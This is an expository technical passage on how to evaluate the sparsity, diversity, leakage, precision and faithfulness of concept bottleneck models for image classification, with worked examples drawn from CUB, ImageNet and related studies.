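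Very high entropies are not ideal either. A concept active in every image has an entropy close to 6.9 but gives no information about any of them. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that some training runs produced concepts active in more than 60% of the data points, and they preferred runs with fewer of these.

*FaCT* also uses "diversity" to mean the size of the image area a concept covers, measured as the number of pixels needed to account for 80% of the concept's positive attribution. Two plots in the same paper can therefore show different quantities called diversity.

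### Different reasons for the same prediction

A prediction can have several valid explanations, as Canizales and colleagues found for pictures of cars. Alternative explanations can also come from a Rashomon set, a group of separate models that are about equally accurate.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, train ten CBMs together. The models share a frozen backbone, and each has its own small trainable modules. A diversity term rewards each model for giving an image concept scores unlike those of the other nine:

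diversity of model m = 1 − the average cosine similarity between its concept scores and those of the other models

To count as equally accurate, a model must have a total error close to a reference model's. The tolerance is equivalent to about 1.5 percentage points in both class and concept accuracy.

Models can agree about what is in the picture even when their cosine similarity is low. If one model gives "hooked bill" and "webbed feet" scores of 10 and 1 and another gives them 1 and 10, the similarity is only 0.20. Yet both models count both concepts as present, because all the scores are positive. This may explain how the models could differ so much with little loss of concept accuracy.

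The researchers also report concept coverage. They list each model's ten most important concepts over the whole dataset and count the different concepts across all the lists. With ten models, the result lies between 10 and 100 if the vocabulary is large enough. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, coverage was 59, compared with 43 for models trained separately from different random starting points. On CUB, the figures were 63 and 51. Only models that met the accuracy requirement counted, so a method with fewer successful models had fewer lists. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, the vocabulary had only six concepts, so coverage was six for every method with any successful models.

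The explanations for "beaver" show what the scores mean in practice. One model relied mostly on what beavers lack, including stripes and the ability to fly. Another gave more weight to chewing teeth and small size. Someone who distrusts a concept can switch to a model that uses it less. However, each explanation describes only how one model recognises beavers, and there are other ways to do so.

### High scores with identical explanations

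A model can do well on all three of these measures and still have no diversity between samples. Suppose that an invented model has four bird species and four concepts, and each species has three of the concepts:

| Species | Concepts in every explanation |
|---|---|
| A | hooked bill, webbed feet, pale breast |
| B | hooked bill, webbed feet, long tail |
| C | hooked bill, pale breast, long tail |
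| D | webbed feet, pale breast, long tail |

Every non-zero weight is 1. Each concept scores 1 in every photograph of a species that has it and 0 in all other photographs. A photograph of species A then scores 3 for A and 2 for each of the other species, so the model is always right. Assume that all four species are equally common and that each concept responds strongly to its own part of the bird. A second model is just as accurate but uses four other concepts, such as "crest" and "yellow legs".

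| Kind of diversity | Measure | Score | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one explanation | Diversity@3 | close to 1 | 0.33 to 1 |
| Of the vocabulary | Label entropy | 1.10 | 0 to 1.39 |
| Among alternatives | Jaccard distance between the two models' explanations | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Between samples of a species | Jaccard distance | 0 | 0 to 1 |

A CBM trained on CUB's species-wide labels could come close to this, and nothing in the first three rows would reveal it.

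## When short or varied explanations mislead

The sparsity and diversity scores of a model's explanations don't depend on the names of its concepts. If someone gave every concept in the gull model an unrelated name, the number of concepts per explanation and the distances between explanations would stay the same. Good scores therefore mean little until someone has checked the concepts.

### Concepts with random weights

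A simple check is to replace the concepts with meaningless ones and see whether accuracy falls. Srivastava and colleagues proved that sometimes it need not fall at all. Suppose the backbone turns each image into a vector z of d numbers, and an untrained concept layer mixes these into k scores using random weights. An ordinary classifier would compute a class score directly from the backbone's numbers, as f(z) = w·z + b. The theorem limits how far the best weighted sum of the k random scores is from f(z), on average:

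mean squared error ≤ λ × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖², when k is less than d

mean squared error = 0, when k is d or more

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the classifier's squared weights, and λ is the largest variance of z along any direction. Neither depends on k, so the bound falls linearly as k grows.

The proof relies on symmetry. The k scores measure z along k random directions, so the final layer can reproduce only the part of w that lies in their span. Because all directions are equally likely, that part has on average k/d of w's squared length. Once k reaches d, the final layer can reproduce all of w.

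The backbone for CUB produces 512 numbers. The bound is 75% of its maximum with 128 random concepts, 50% with 256, and zero with 512. Srivastava and colleagues used 512 concepts in their random baseline on CUB, so with a dense final layer it could have copied the black box perfectly.

Suppose a backbone outputs only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the gull score is 2z₁ + z₂. Two random concepts, "teapot" and "violin", have the scores z₁ + 2z₂ and z₁ − z₂, which add up to the gull score for every possible image. For an image with z = (3, 1), the explanation would be "teapot 5, violin 2". It is short and adds up to the correct score of 7, but the reader learns nothing from it.

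The argument for k ≥ d also applies to trained concepts if the concept layer is linear and d of its concepts are independent. The M-CBM of De Santis and colleagues has 2,648 concepts on ImageNet and a backbone with 2,048 features, so a dense final layer could probably recover the black box's accuracy whatever the concepts were called. De Santis and colleagues also cite studies in which about half as many concepts as features were enough. Their CUB model, with 278 concepts for 512 features, is just above that.

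Sparsity limits the effect because each random score contains only a small part of the information needed to identify a class. If gull could use only one concept in the two-number example, that concept would be either z₁ + 2z₂ or z₁ − z₂, and neither is proportional to 2z₁ + z₂. On CIFAR10, Srivastava and colleagues found that the untrained layer came close to the best possible accuracy when each class could use many concepts, but its accuracy dropped quickly as NEC (the average number of non-zero weights per class) fell.

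The theorem does not establish how much protection a limit of five concepts gives. Five random concepts fixed in advance would leave the bound at 99% of its maximum, but training chooses the five most useful of the 512 separately for each class. The bound also applies to errors in the score, and an inaccurate score can still rank the right class first. This helps explain how the untrained layer could reach 68.91% accuracy on CUB at NEC=5, when guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

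### Concepts with random names

An untrained layer can't reveal faults in how concepts get their labels, because it skips that step. De Santis and colleagues kept the training but changed the concept names. They drew random words of three to eight letters from a word list and put "bird" in front of each, producing concepts such as "bird pizza". The prefix made the annotating model more likely to mark the concept as present in at least some images. Each method received as many random names as it had real ones.

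With random concept names, VLG-CBM came close to the black box's 76.67% accuracy on CUB, with an NCC (the average number of concepts that cover most of a class score) of only about 1.5. It did about as well with its real concepts, so neither the names nor the number of concepts affected accuracy much. At NEC=5, VLG-CBM had beaten the untrained layer by 6.88 points on the same dataset. The result with random names suggests that this lead came from the way VLG-CBM labels images, not from the meaning of its concepts.

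VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. Suppose gull is the only class with the concept "bird pizza". The object detector searches for a bird pizza only in photographs of gulls, so every "present" label belongs to a gull. All other photographs count as not having the concept. The concept layer then learns to recognise gulls, and the final layer needs only one weight to predict them. A limit on the number of concepts can't prevent this, because the score for one concept is enough to identify the class.

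The detector's errors probably add to the problem. When Srivastava and colleagues compared its labels with CUB's own, the detector found about 97% of the concepts that were present, but about 28% of its "present" labels were wrong. When concepts are annotated by class, the wrong labels also fall only on the assigned classes, so they help to identify the class.

The modified VLG-CBM that De Santis and colleagues compared with M-CBM fixes this fault by searching for every concept in every image. Its accuracy on CUB is 69.12% at NCC=5, more than six points below the original's 75.79% at NEC=5, even though NEC=5 is usually the stricter limit. With this fix, accuracy again depends on the number of concepts, as expected if the concepts carry real information. But real concept names did only slightly better than random ones, and only when NCC was low.

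M-CBM did better, as it was more accurate with real concepts than with random names at an NCC of 3 to 5, but from about 10 upwards the two were similar. On CUB, then, the names add little or nothing to accuracy once an explanation has ten concepts. This may also be why M-CBM's large lead over LF-CBM at NCC=5 nearly disappears at higher levels, where both models could be using class information unrelated to the names.

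De Santis and colleagues write that controlling NCC is "still not enough to eliminate leakage", because models trained on random words remain far more accurate than chance. A paper that reports accuracy at several levels of sparsity should therefore also report the accuracy of models trained on random words at the same levels. The gap between the two curves shows the value of the concepts better than either curve alone.

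The gap may understate that value somewhat. An annotating model asked to find a "bird pizza" could consistently pick out round, mottled birds, and the classifier would then be using a real visual property under a silly name. This is hardly better for a reader than a concept that is really a code for the class, but the fault is slightly different.

### Measuring the leak in a single concept

When true concept labels are available, one can measure leakage directly by comparing how much a concept's score and its true label reveal about the class. In bits:

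leakage = information(score, class) − information(true label, class)

Suppose four species, A to D, are equally common, and only A and B have hooked bills. Identifying the species takes two bits of information. The true label for "hooked bill" supplies one, because it separates A and B from C and D. If the model's score for "hooked bill" is always 2.0 for A, 1.8 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.1 for D, then with a cut-off of 1 it matches the true label every time, and the model would pass a test of concept accuracy. But the exact score identifies the species, so it carries two bits, and the bit that the true label doesn't supply is leakage.

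An easier test is to replace each score with a yes or a no and retrain the final layer. In this example, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50% because the model could no longer tell A from B or C from D. Accuracy can also fall without a leak, since a score could reasonably reflect how hooked a bill is. The test would also miss "bird pizza", because a yes alone reveals the class. Catching that requires the true labels, and De Santis and colleagues point out that CBMs with automatically generated concepts usually have none.

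Another measure is how quickly accuracy falls as one removes the most important concepts. A slow fall suggests that class information is spread over many concepts. Srivastava and colleagues object that the result depends on how many concepts the model uses, since accuracy must reach its minimum once all of them are gone. A model that relied on "bird pizza" alone would reach that minimum after one removal and so appear free of leakage.

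### Checking that the concepts are in the picture

An explanation can also be short because the model names a few things that aren't there. *Clarity* tests for this on datasets in which people have labelled the concepts in each image. Its metric, also called Clarity, combines three shares:

- **Sparsity (S):** the share of the vocabulary that is inactive for an image.
- **Precision (P):** the share of the active concepts that the labels confirm.
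- **Accuracy (A):** the share of images that the model classifies correctly.

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

The combined score is the harmonic mean of sparsity (S), precision (P) and accuracy (A), so it is pulled towards the smallest of the three. The best model on CUB had S = 0.966, P = 0.538 and A = 0.775, which gives 0.72. A more accurate model had S = 0.837, P = 0.153 and A = 0.832, which gives only about 0.34. The vocabulary has 312 attributes, so the first model lists about 11 per photograph, of which roughly six are right. The second lists about 51, of which roughly eight are right.

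When precision is low, many of the attributes a reader sees are false. One example is a photograph of chaparral, a type of dry shrubland, from SUN, a dataset of scenes with 102 possible attributes. People had labelled 13 of them as present in the photograph. One model selected 20 attributes, of which 10 were correct. Another selected 54, of which 11 were correct, so its list had one more true attribute and 33 more false ones.

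Precision has to be compared with chance. A model that activated nearly all of CUB's attributes had a precision of 10.6%, so about one attribute in ten is present in a typical photograph, and random choices would be right about that often. When the researchers trained two existing methods on CUB's attributes, Post-hoc CBM had a precision of 10.9% and LF-CBM had 16.9%. Post-hoc CBM still classified 55.5% of the birds correctly, although the attributes it listed were hardly more accurate than random ones. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat harsh, because these methods were designed for larger vocabularies.

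Claims that a concept is absent need a different reference level. If nine attributes in ten are missing from a photograph, claims such as "NOT red belly" will be right about 90% of the time even if a model makes them at random. Srivastava and colleagues found that such claims made up 23.10% of LF-CBM's top five concepts for CUB photographs and 0.56% of VLG-CBM's. Reports should therefore give precision separately for present and absent concepts. The share of all attributes that a model labels correctly is a poor substitute for precision, since a model that never detected anything would score about 90%.

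The labels contain errors too. A single person without expert knowledge labelled each CUB attribute, and "red belly" and "rufous belly" are easy to confuse. When De Santis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the photographs one at a time, its labels matched the CUB labels 74% of the time. Some concepts counted as false may therefore be present.

Clarity is also less sensitive to the length of an explanation than its formula suggests. Halving the active concepts from 20 to 10 out of 312 raises S only from 0.936 to 0.968. With the best model's precision and accuracy, this would raise Clarity from 0.711 to 0.717. The next table shows models on CUB that always keep the K highest-scoring concepts.

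| Concepts kept (K) | Accuracy | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.6% | 80.3% | 0.31 |
| 8 | 34.1% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 16 | 47.8% | 67.6% | 0.56 |
| 32 | 60.7% | 54.7% | 0.57 |
| 64 | 70.8% | 38.3% | 0.52 |

Clarity is highest for explanations with 32 concepts, and nearly half of those concepts are wrong. Someone who wants short, correct explanations would do better to look directly at the number of concepts and the precision.

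Many datasets have no concept labels, so De Santis and colleagues had the annotating models label the test images as well. They then measured how often a concept's score was higher for an image with the concept than for one without it, where chance is 50%. On CUB, M-CBM averaged 90.0% and the repaired VLG-CBM averaged 62.0%. The worst tenth of the repaired VLG-CBM's concepts averaged 45.6%, below chance. Each model was tested against labels from its own annotator, so a high figure shows that a concept is learnable and consistent, but not necessarily true. Checking a random sample by hand is safer, and about 400 listed concepts would be enough to estimate precision to within five percentage points.

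### What people trusted

*Clarity* also tested its metric on 50 people. Each participant saw 30 examples from a pool of 800 (100 CUB photographs, each explained by eight models). The examples showed the active concepts and their contributions, in green if they supported the classification and red if they opposed it. Participants then judged whether the model had classified the image correctly, from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). A model's trust score is the average of these ratings.

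| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.975 |
| Geometric mean of the three shares | 0.967 |
| Precision | 0.940 |
| Arithmetic mean of the three shares | 0.912 |
| Sparsity | 0.632 |
| Accuracy | −0.468 |

The correlations are based on eight data points, one per model. With so few, the 95% interval for the correlation between precision and trust runs from about 0.70 to 0.99, which is too wide to establish that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. The models also fall into two groups with very different trust scores. Those that learned concepts from labelled images averaged 0.79, and those that relied on CLIP's matching of images to text averaged −0.03, so any measure that separates the two groups will correlate well with trust.

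The difference between the groups is still evidence that people trust explanations more when more of the listed concepts are right. There is much less evidence that they care about length. Leaving sparsity out of Clarity gave the same correlation of 0.975, and sparsity alone had no statistically significant correlation with trust.

Average trust over all images can't show whether an explanation helped people judge the model, because a helpful explanation should make people more confident when the model is right and less confident when it is wrong. If anything, people placed more trust in the less accurate models, although with eight models that could easily be chance.

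### Checking that each concept is one thing

A polysemantic feature, which responds to several unrelated things, counts as one concept in NEC and NCC, but a reader has to work out which of its meanings applies. The models that Norrenbrock and colleagues build with five features per class can have this problem because each feature serves many classes. On ImageNet, 50 features serve 1,000 classes, so each feature is used for 100 classes on average, and few nameable properties apply to that many.

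MonoQPM takes a finished model and splits its features into separate concepts. For each feature, it collects the training images in which the feature should be active and records which units inside the network are switched on. It compresses each record to a single number in the way that best separates the classes. It then groups these numbers into clusters, using a statistical criterion that penalises extra clusters to choose how many there are. If there are two clusters, the feature becomes two concepts, and each class keeps the concepts to which its images belong.

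To test the method, Norrenbrock and colleagues merged CUB with a dataset of 196 types of car. Birds and cars have almost nothing in common except colour, so a feature used for both must have at least two meanings. Many features in the merged model, CUBCars, were used for both. Among all pairs of classes that shared a concept, the proportion in which both were birds or both were cars rose from 0.62 before splitting to 1.00 afterwards. A feature used for 20 birds and 20 cars would score 0.49, so the unsplit features were not far from an even mixture.

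The perfect score comes from an easy case, because photographs of birds and cars look very different. On CUB alone, splitting raised the similarity between classes sharing a concept, measured with human attribute labels, only from 0.64 to 0.70. A simpler method that cut each feature into three concepts reached 0.73. Any sensible split should raise similarity somewhat, since classes in smaller groups tend to be more alike.

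Predictions give better evidence that the meanings are real. A feature that means both "hooked bill" and "wheel arch" will raise the scores of some car classes whenever an image shows a gull. After the feature is split, only classes with the relevant concept get higher scores. On ImageNet, when lists of candidate classes had to include the right one 88% of the time, MonoQPM's lists were 66% as long as those of the unsplit model.

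On average, MonoQPM found 2.6 concepts per feature on CUBCars and 4.9 on ImageNet, so five features contain about 13 concepts on CUBCars and about 25 on ImageNet. A class does not use all of them. For the Western Gull, MonoQPM kept one concept from each of five features, so the explanation still has five entries. But in the unsplit model, a reader would see five features with around 13 possible meanings and no indication of which applied. To understand the whole CUBCars model, someone would have to learn about 132 concepts instead of 50 features.

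These counts are rough. When the researchers tried other ways to cluster the images or describe them, the average on CUBCars ranged from 2.1 to 14.6 concepts per feature. If nobody has checked the features for multiple meanings, readers could reasonably treat a count of five as a minimum. They could also look at a varied sample of the images that activate each feature, because the few with the highest activation may all show the same meaning.

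### Checking the explanation against the calculation

A complete list of contributions accounts exactly for the step from concepts to class, but published lists are seldom complete. For one CUB photograph, LaBo's top five concepts included "one of the most beautiful north american songbirds" and contributed about 0.02 each. The other concepts contributed 41.25 in total, so the list accounts for only about 0.25% of the total. In an LM4CV explanation, the two largest contributions were +141.48 and +100.07, but the concepts left off the list added up to −257.02. Readers can spot both problems in a minute by comparing the listed contributions with the remainder.

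If a new classifier can be trained to predict the model's output from its concept scores, that is only weak evidence that the explanation is faithful, as the theorem on random concepts shows. On CUB, such a classifier would succeed even with 512 scores for concepts unrelated to birds, such as teapots and violins. A test of faithfulness has to use the contributions as the reader sees them.

When a CBM stands in for another model, it should also reach the same decisions on individual images. De Santis and colleagues describe M-CBMs as possible "interpretable approximations" of the black box, and support this by comparing accuracies. But two models that are each right about 70% of the time could disagree on up to 60% of the images if they make mistakes on different ones. The share of images on which the two models agree would be a more direct measure and is easy to compute.

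The step from image to concepts is harder to check. De Santis and colleagues regard it as an open problem for all CBMs, because there is no systematic way to tell whether a model learned the intended concept or something that tends to accompany it. One partial test is to change something that isn't in the explanation. Srivastava and colleagues did this, in effect, with Waterbirds, a dataset that puts birds from CUB in front of other backgrounds. VLG-CBM's accuracy fell from 75.79% to 69.83%, and the black box's fell from 76.70% to the same 69.83%.

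They take this as a sign that VLG-CBM generalises as well as the black box. It also suggests that the background affects the concept scores, even though the explanations they print mention only the bird. Some of the fall may come from the unnatural look of the combined pictures. The opposite test is to change something the explanation does mention. Covering the gull's feet, for example, should lower the score for "webbed feet" and hardly change the score for "hooked bill".

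MonoQPM's explanations show why such tests are needed. To decide which meaning of a feature is present in an image, MonoQPM finds which of the feature's classes has the highest score and reports the concept belonging to that class. Norrenbrock and colleagues chose this rule so that splitting would not change the model's top prediction. But suppose the model misclassifies a gull as a hatchback, and one of its features covers both hooked bills and wheel arches. The explanation will then report a wheel arch, even if the bill activated the feature. Because the reported concept follows from the predicted class, it isn't independent evidence for that prediction.

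### Effects on diversity scores

Wrong concepts tend to raise diversity between samples. Suppose a model correctly lists the same three concepts for two nearly identical photographs of a gull, then adds two false concepts to each list, all four of them different. The explanations share three of seven concepts, so the Jaccard distance is 0.57 when it should be 0. Incomplete lists can also raise diversity. When contributions are as close together as LaBo's, a tiny change in the scores could replace all five listed concepts without affecting the decision.

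Annotation by class lowers the diversity of explanations within a class. If "bird pizza" really means "gull", every gull gets the same explanation and the distance between those explanations is 0, even if the average distance over all pairs of images is high. Other kinds of leakage have less predictable effects. Random mixtures of the backbone's features change from image to image, so a model with random names could have quite varied explanations. Its diversity within each class would be a useful baseline for the model with real names.

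Polysemantic features hide real differences between explanations. If one feature responds to spread wings in one photograph of a gull and to webbed feet in another, both explanations list the same feature and the distance between them is 0. Splitting the feature by meaning would make the distance 1. But splitting can also create a false difference if the clusters reflect lighting or camera angle rather than meaning.

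People could delete the false concepts, separate the meanings of each feature, and then recompute the distances for a sample of images. If the score changes a lot, the original score mostly came from errors in the concepts.
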